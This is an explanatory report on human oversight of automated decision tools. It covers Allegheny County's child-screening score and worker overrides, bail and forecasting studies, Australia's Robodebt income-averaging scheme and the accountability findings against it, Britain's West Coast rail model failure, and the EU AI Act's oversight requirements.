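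Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2019) had described it more narrowly, as the likelihood of a foster care placement. Placement can differ from harm, since a child left in an abusive home counts as a low-risk outcome and a child removed without good reason counts as a high-risk one. Workers cannot fix this by overriding individual scores, because the problem lies in the choice of what to predict.

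### What the fault did and how workers responded

The tool took its inputs from a live database, and some of the queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long record could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close. Some of the differences had a legitimate cause, such as a change in who the suspected perpetrator was.

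The researchers left out reports that had no score, that the county had to investigate by law, or that concerned a family already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports.

| Reports | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports displayed with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Reports displayed with a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
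| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags. They did better with scores that were too low. When a report should have been flagged but its displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers screened it in about as often as they did flagged reports. When scores were too high, workers screened in fewer reports only if the displayed score was in the highest range.

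Investigators' later decisions also supported the workers. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the investigators probably knew the same family history as the workers.

Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. Bainbridge worried about this kind of loss of skill.

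A worker who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern, so it does not show that the workers noticed the errors. Reports with scores that were too low involved more troubled histories than other reports with the same displayed score, so anyone who read the records would have screened in more of them.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they still screened in around 45% of reports, but they chose more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones. They screened in 71% of reports whose correct score called for a flag, up from 58% before the launch. The displayed score cannot fully explain this increase, because workers screened in such reports at about the same rate even when the displayed score was low. They may have begun reading the records more carefully.

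A "correct" score in this study is only the score the tool would have produced without the fault, which may not reflect whether the child was in danger. The fault affected inputs that workers could look up, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle errors they could not see, such as a badly fitted formula.

The workers corrected individual cases but did not find the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records. The county could have found the fault without its call workers by recalculating a sample of scores each week and comparing them with the scores the tool had displayed.

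### When an override helps

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and a share *e* of them are wrong. A reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share *s* of the right ones. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who catches 60% of the tool's errors.

| Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
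|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 (5% of 900) | 85 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 (10% of 900) | 130 |
| 40 | 24 | 48 (5% of 960) | 64 |

The reviewer is equally good in the first and last rows, but the tool is better in the last, so there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. At these rates, the reviewer does more harm than good when the tool is wrong in fewer than about 7.7% of cases. For yes-or-no answers, a simpler test is whether more than half of the overrides are right.

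By that test, overriding Allegheny's flags would have helped only if about 40% of the flags were mistaken, assuming every correct flag called for an investigation. The real share was probably lower, because most scores were right or nearly right. But the county never expected workers to follow every flag. A family with a high score may have been investigated the month before, or the caller may have described nothing that counts as neglect. Agreement with the corrected score is therefore a poor measure of whether workers decided well.

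The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, so an agency may accept many unnecessary visits for each child it finds. It can't accept too many, though, because investigators have limited time and an extra visit to one family probably means one fewer to another.

### Sales forecasts and bail decisions

Companies can check their adjustments more easily, because they soon learn how much they sold. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's estimate of demand. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward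 ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives separate figures for the three manufacturers and the retailer.

| Change to the forecast | Wrong direction | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 28% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
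| Retailer, downward | 21% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, upward | 51% | 21.2% | 43.2% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they chose the right direction about as often as a coin toss would have. The manufacturers' upward changes look useful by the median, but they increased the average error from 29% to 40% because some were very wrong.

The size of a change probably indicates how much the planner knew. A planner who has heard about a big promotion has a reason to make a large change, but one who moves a forecast by 3% may be reacting to random variation. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by less than usual, they chose the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. Optimism seems the most likely explanation for the difference between upward and downward changes.

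Judges are harder to assess because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. A simple comparison of outcomes would therefore mislead. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges departed from 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. Defendants come before judges more or less at random, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges indicates roughly how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers used this to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

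Overriding the algorithm increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. The review *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the sample was small, at 62 judges. But the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they cannot easily defend the result by citing other aims.

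### Abandoning a tool after seeing it fail

People also override models because they have lost confidence in them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Some participants first saw how well a statistical model performed. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own (in one experiment, another person's).

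The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and almost twice as large in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform the person. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to rely on that person.

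This matters because staff who use a tool will eventually see it fail. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. To keep staff using the tool, an organisation could therefore allow small changes, although judging by the sales data, many of them will probably make the forecast slightly worse.

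### Why the results differ

Information that the person has and the model lacks seems to matter most. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records, and a planner may know about a promotion. But extra information is not enough. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data available to it. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

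Quick feedback probably helps people learn which hunches to follow only if somebody records each override with its reason and later checks how it turned out. The retailer had the fastest feedback, from weekly sales, but made the worst upward changes. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast just after a change in the wrong direction, they were wrong again 43% of the time. Planners find out within weeks how their changes turned out, whereas a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and a call worker may hear nothing more about a family after screening out the report.

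Incentives can also work against accuracy. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought that company politics influenced their forecasts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges in competitive elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny had made the judges more obedient but no more accurate.

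Advice can change incentives too. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40% more common in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the advice have some protection from blame if the defendant commits a crime.

This explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly, because no study here varied information, feedback and incentives separately. The evidence is strongest for information.

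### Recent field studies

The best evidence that staff can improve on a tool comes from a randomized trial in another child-protection agency. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five people discuss each report. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score similar to Allegheny's. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell, though that decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

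The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated no more families than before and no more of the high-scoring ones. But investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it did not. The tool's inputs covered only the past, not the current report. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams did with it. This estimate is less certain because no group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone.

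Staff can also dismiss a score by citing real weaknesses of such tools, whether or not they matter in the case at hand. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they seldom changed their decision, and said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context.

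A trial in university admissions found even less response to scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models that placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but people who give a score so little weight will also gain little from it when it is right.

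Fairness, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to let people override a tool. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and others which found that Allegheny's algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in, and that workers reduced it to 9%. But they also cite Albright's finding that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations in favour of harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

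### The tool today

In late October 2026, the county said it was still using the tool to "support, not replace, professional judgment". Allegheny County DHS also points to outside evaluations and to an ethical review that found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

Critics have focused on disability. HRDAG (2023), a human rights group that analysed the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that the ACLU and the US Justice Department were concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" disabled parents. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes many such removals. The ruling does not decide whether they are right. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR expects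 a trial to examine the algorithm too if the parties don't settle.

Families would have trouble finding out whether a wrong score affected them. According to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores. A parent may be able to point out an error in a record but cannot tell whether it changed the score the call worker saw.

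## Australia's Robodebt scheme, and who answers for an automated calculation

Allegheny County's call workers could override a risk score. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government gave a much simpler calculation more authority, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The government divided a person's yearly pay into equal fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits, and demanded money back unless they could explain the difference.

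The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) contains the commission's overview of its findings.

### A false debt from correct arithmetic

Under the Social Security Act 1991, Australian benefits depend on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no pay. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had records of the income recipients reported each fortnight. The tax office had records of what their employers had paid them, but often only as a total for the July-to-June financial year.

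Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job. From January to June they claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Spread over the year, their pay is

26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

To see how large a debt this creates, take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earning $1,000 would be entitled to only

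500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | $50 |
| False debt | None | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

Robodebt usually added a penalty of 10%, which would bring the demand to $6,435. The person owes nothing.

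Robodebt's mistake was to infer what somebody earned in a particular fortnight by dividing their yearly total by 26. This calculation is a model, though few people would call it one, because it assumes that people earn the same amount all year. Verification would not have revealed the mistake, because the division was correct. Finding it required validation, which meant checking the assumption against what people actually earned each fortnight.

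Averaging understates the person's pay in the first half of the year by exactly as much as it overstates it in the second, but the errors don't cancel because the person claimed nothing in the first half. They also wouldn't cancel for someone with the same pattern of pay who stayed enrolled all year. That person is due $500 in each of 13 fortnights, or $6,500, while averaging allows 26 payments of $50, or $1,300. Under these rules the benefit reaches zero at $1,100 of pay a fortnight, so pay above that has no further effect until averaging moves it into other fortnights, where it reduces the benefit.

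Income averaging works for people with steady pay. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged pay could establish a debt only if further evidence showed that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. That condition is close to a validated range for the method, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to meet it. Like the model used to assess the foam strike on Columbia, the calculation produced a result even for cases it could not handle.

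The false debt in the example depends on how the employer filled in a form. If the employer had given the dates of the job as July to December, the system would have spread the pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

The department could have tested the method with little effort, because its staff had been reviewing individual cases for years, often with detailed pay records from employers. They could have applied the averaging method to the yearly totals from several hundred finished cases and counted how often the result matched the records. Those cases were not typical, because staff had picked the ones most likely to involve an overpayment, but the department would have needed a good reason to use a method that failed on them.

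### The people who used to check

Before Robodebt, the department already matched tax data against benefit records, and it used a mismatch as a reason to look at a file. Each year it chose about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient, and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The department raised any debt only after this review. Officers sometimes averaged a person's pay, but in limited circumstances and often with that person's agreement that the result was right.

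The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected the reviews to save $1.1 billion, which depended on doing most of the work online with as few staff as possible. The designers therefore set out to remove the cost of human checks. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

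Recipients now had to do what the officers had done. The department sent them the employer's figure and asked them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not show why the figure was misleading, the system averaged their pay and raised a debt. Some cases went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. To push people online, the department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

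The scheme treated a lack of reply as evidence, though an unanswered letter doesn't show what somebody earned in a fortnight three years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 12,000 of the 20,000 letters the department began sending each week in September 2016 would go unanswered. Many letters had gone to old addresses or to online accounts that former welfare recipients no longer read.

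Replying did not help some people, who confirmed the figure because it was their correct pay for the year. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread it over the whole period. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged pay against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. The notices did not explain the calculation, so few people could have found the mistake even if they suspected one.

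The system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same pay twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Testing could have caught these faults, but fixing them all would not have removed the false debt in the example.

The planned savings in staff did not last. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers, mainly to cope with enquiries.

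### Five years of legal advice

Officials were warned about averaging before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea in 2014.

| Date | Who advised | Advice on averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | It might not be consistent with the law | The budget proposal stated that no new law was needed |
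| Early 2017 | A lawyer in the same department | Acceptable "as a last resort" | Officials used it to defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Not permissible (draft advice) | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | No statutory basis in the case before the court | Human Services recalculated that debt and sought more advice |
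| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Averaged pay alone cannot prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the departments had a budget proposal, which Cabinet later approved. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

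Outside checks came close to stopping the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined it in early 2017 after weeks of news stories about wrong debts. Social Services first supplied only the favourable 2017 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for more, officials handed over the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information" and that its rules captured what the law required.

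The report's words about available information describe verification, which checks whether a system applies its rules to the data it has. The system did this, but the data could not show what people had earned in each fortnight. Ministers still cited the report for more than two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed disputed government decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging could not by itself prove that anyone had been overpaid. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one person's success did little to help others. Allegheny's call workers also corrected cases one by one, but Human Services, unlike them, had a written explanation of what caused the errors.

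### What it cost and who paid

The Royal Commission reported that the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), gave slightly higher figures of at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. Beach also recorded many documented cases of deaths connected with the debts.

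In 2021 the Federal Court approved a $112 million settlement of a class action against the government. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. That led to a larger settlement, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

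About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the Robodebt settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on whether the government had collected money from them, or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, as of October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, by which time some people will have waited more than a decade.

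SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The two settlements and the cancelled debts add up to about that much, so most of the cost appears to be money the government was never entitled to claim.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission criticized ministers and senior officials, and in a sealed chapter it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal agency. The agency decided in 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a different team investigated.

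The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March 2026, found that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and their admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

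The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The Royal Commission had thought that Morrison knew the proposal relied on averaging and that he had been warned averaging was unlawful. The Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his department and on a summary from the finance department. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in that year's social services budget, and the committee of ministers that approved it met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members seldom read the full proposals. On this view, a minister is ultimately responsible for a misleading proposal but not necessarily personally at fault.

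That account of what a busy minister would notice is believable but alarming, because it means the people who could stop the scheme were relying on a checklist that officials had filled in wrongly. The agency said the causes included a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure on staff and "profound ignorance of social security law" in the responsible branch. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms, but pointed out that serious maladministration is not corruption.

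Others judged the politicians more harshly. The *Government Response* (2023), issued by a government whose party had been in opposition during the scheme, held former ministers ultimately responsible. The judge, Beach, called Robodebt "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". But Beach was deciding whether a settlement was fair, so no court has tried the claim that particular officials knowingly broke the law. The compensation comes from public funds.

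The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said departments should record the basis for their assumptions when they propose measures to recover money. It also said that where the government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules. The commission also wanted a body with power to audit automated decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. The prime minister's department told the anti-corruption investigators that by February 2026 the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

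Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures. None of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations requires a named person to approve an automated calculation before anyone uses it. Britain had introduced such a rule after a failure of its own.

### Britain's West Coast rail contest

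On 3 October 2012 the British government cancelled a competition to run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line, after officials found serious technical flaws in how they had conducted it. The Department for Transport had to decide how large a subordinated loan facility each bidder should provide, with riskier bids needing larger ones. Under such a facility, a train operator's backers promise to lend it money if revenue falls short, and they are repaid only after other creditors.

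The department estimated the risk with its GDP Resilience Model, which it had built for another purpose. Oldfield and Haig (2021), in *Analytical modelling and UK Government policy*, draw on the official inquiries to report that the department asked one bidder, First Group, for a smaller facility than its bid required and another, Virgin Trains, for a larger one. This exposed the department to a legal challenge, and the cancellation cost taxpayers tens of millions of pounds.

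Staff told an inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw that they had reviewed the model several times, but they had no documents showing what they had checked, and there was no record of an audit. The department had also decided not to use outside financial advisers, to save money. Its most senior civil servant was deliberately kept from the details for reasons of commercial confidentiality. The project was supposed to have a senior responsible owner in charge of it, but the inquiry found that people were unclear about who was responsible for what.

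The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the top official at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models. His 2013 review led to the first edition of the civil service's Aqua Book. The review also set out how a department should decide which models need the most attention and who must approve them.

British government departments first had to list their business-critical models, those that could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage if built or used wrongly. The Ministry of Defence listed about 60, or 13% of the total, which implies about 460 across government. Models qualified because of the damage they could cause, however simple they were. Dividing a year's pay by 26 could therefore qualify, whereas American bank supervisors now exclude simple arithmetic from their guidance on models.

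The amount of checking depends on the risk. For a minor model, it may be enough for the developer to rebuild part of it and see whether the results agree. For a more important one, the department can bring in a reviewer from another team or an outside expert, publish the model for anyone to criticize, or hire professional auditors. Somebody should also periodically review any model in regular use, in case its purpose has changed.

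Every business-critical model needs a senior responsible owner, Britain's version of the accountable owner. The owner signs to confirm that the checks were suitable and people followed them, that users understand the model's main assumptions, limits and risks, and that they are using its results appropriately. If the owner cannot confirm all this, the department should not use the model until the problem is fixed.

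An honest owner would probably have found it hard to sign off on Robodebt. The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilot. Cabinet could not have understood the main assumption, because the proposal left it out. Anyone who had read the 2014 legal advice would have struggled to confirm that averaged pay was an appropriate basis for raising debts. Requiring a signature adds no technical knowledge that the officials lacked, but it makes one person put together three answers that different people held at Robodebt.

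### Do departments follow the rules?

Oldfield and Haig looked for progress eight years later and found little. They compared the West Coast inquiries with evidence that modellers gave to a House of Lords committee in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The modellers described the same lack of time and difficulty in challenging decisions. They typically had two or three days to answer a request, often over a weekend. Checks ranged from none to comparing a figure from a press conference with a model that might itself be untested.

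One modeller's main complaint was that officials kept asking about measures for the whole population, such as lockdown, and hardly used the models to study how to shield the people most at risk. Under the British rules, this problem falls to the model's owner, because a technical reviewer can confirm that a model suits the question it was built for without considering whether that was the right question.

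This evidence is weaker than an audit. It covers one subject in an emergency, comes from people who were unhappy with how the government had used their work, and doesn't show how departments treat an ordinary forecast of pension costs. An auditor would sample models from each department's list, ask to see the owner's sign-off, and check whether the reviews behind it took place. The auditor would also need to look for important models missing from the list, because a department can score perfectly by listing only the models it has checked.

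Disclosure figures can also make departments look more transparent than they are. Macpherson's review classed about half of the models as transparent because outsiders could see their outputs. Oldfield and Haig object that seeing the outputs is not enough, and Robodebt supports their objection. Every recipient saw the output, a bill, but hardly anyone could tell how the department had calculated it.

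Oldfield and Haig also think the original Aqua Book covered technical checks fairly well but neglected leadership and resources. Resources matter because an owner who has no time to read the assumptions can still sign the form.

### Naming an owner without creating a scapegoat

A named owner gives an organisation somebody to blame. After the West Coast failure, the department could have dismissed the senior responsible owner and declared the matter closed, but punishing either that person or the civil servant at the top would not have improved the next loan calculation. Oldfield and Haig suggest that the owner may have lacked the right qualifications or the time to be involved, and the civil servant was not allowed to see the details. An owner's signature can also make colleagues less careful, because they assume the owner has dealt with any doubts.

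The usual reply is that whoever names an owner must also give them authority and information. The British rules partly do this. Owners have real authority because they can keep a model out of use by refusing to sign, and analysts and policy staff are supposed to work closely enough with them that they can ask the right questions. Owners also sign off on specific statements, which the flight-simulator experiments on accountability suggest probably works better than giving them a general title.

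Ministers could have stopped Robodebt in March 2015, but officials held the lawyers' advice, and the proposal that reached Cabinet omitted it. Naming Morrison or Campbell as the owner of the calculation would not have solved this problem by itself, because an owner who received the same false assurances might well have signed.

Owners therefore need some information that does not pass through the people who want the tool approved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission proposed attaching a formal opinion from an independent lawyer to any similar budget measure, and thought such advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in its original form. Once the scheme was running, an owner could also have asked for every tribunal decision against it and a monthly sample of debts recalculated from payslips.

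The reply can become an excuse if owners are answerable only for what somebody chose to tell them. The investigators accepted that Human Services had assured Wilson in 2015 that it would not use averaging, but they counted her failure to monitor whether it kept that promise among the causes of her later conduct. It seems fair to judge owners by what they asked as well as what they knew, and to treat an owner who asked and was deceived differently from one who never asked.

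Pleading ignorance also becomes harder as time passes. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. Beach thought that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. The scheme ran for almost three more years. An owner appointed in January 2017 would have had the necessary information and could have been held to account for every debt raised afterwards.

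By then some of the scheme's designers were moving to other jobs, and both officials found to have acted corruptly have since retired. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could still face an inquiry into their conduct. Macpherson's review had described a related problem with models, which can end up in a department that did not build them after a government reorganisation. When a model's owner leaves, the successor should sign for it after reading the assumptions and any advice against using it.

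## European law: which tools must have human oversight

European law requires people to oversee calculations in two main ways. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, whatever the technology. A tool can come under both laws, one of them or neither. Australia's income-averaging calculation, for example, would probably fall outside the AI Act because it only divides one number by another. It would be far more likely to break the GDPR.

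### What the AI Act counts as AI

Under Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system runs on a machine, operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its inputs how to produce an output, which may be a forecast, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision. It may keep learning after release, but it doesn't have to. Almost any program runs on a machine and produces outputs, so most disputes will be about the word "infers".

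The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer. One is machine learning, in which a computer works out a method from data. The other applies logic to knowledge that experts have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The difference between encoded expertise and written rules is small, and seems to depend on whether the program combines the rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down in advance.

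The guidelines place several common tools outside the Act:

- ordinary spreadsheet software without AI features
- charts, dashboards and statistical tests that only describe data
- a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules
- a forecast that simply repeats an average, such as last week's mean temperature
- a physics simulation, even if machine learning speeds up part of it

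American bank supervisors use a different test, based on whether a method is complex and applies statistical, economic or financial theory. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle what the definition means. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary for lawyers, finds that the definition leaves many questions unanswered, although a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

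### Which AI systems are high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, which are a minority. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, in eight areas such as employment, policing, public benefits and essential private services. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, unless the purpose is to detect fraud.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a lender's system that assesses only companies is not high-risk, and neither is one that a bank uses only to calculate its capital. If the bank also uses that system to decide who gets a loan, the system is high-risk, even if calculating capital is its main purpose. If the bank has separate systems for the two jobs, it has to treat only the credit-scoring system as high-risk. Bank supervisors have a broader concern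 that includes capital models, because a wrong one can bring down the bank.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's status. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as translating applications, but not for one that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, as in credit scoring.

AI can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, explains this test in *High-risk AI systems*.

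### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
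- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles effective challenge in American banking, but it does not require independence, so a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved could still be the overseer.

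Article 14 specifies a particular check only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

The clause on automation bias is unusual for a statute because it names a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the clause puts the duty on providers, although the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting where people use it. A provider can warn a bank's staff about over-reliance, but it can't give them more time for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it, and they want technical standards to draw on the research and hold both providers and deployers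 accountable. The flight simulator experiments support their argument, since awareness reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, also removed machinery from the products that the Act covers directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

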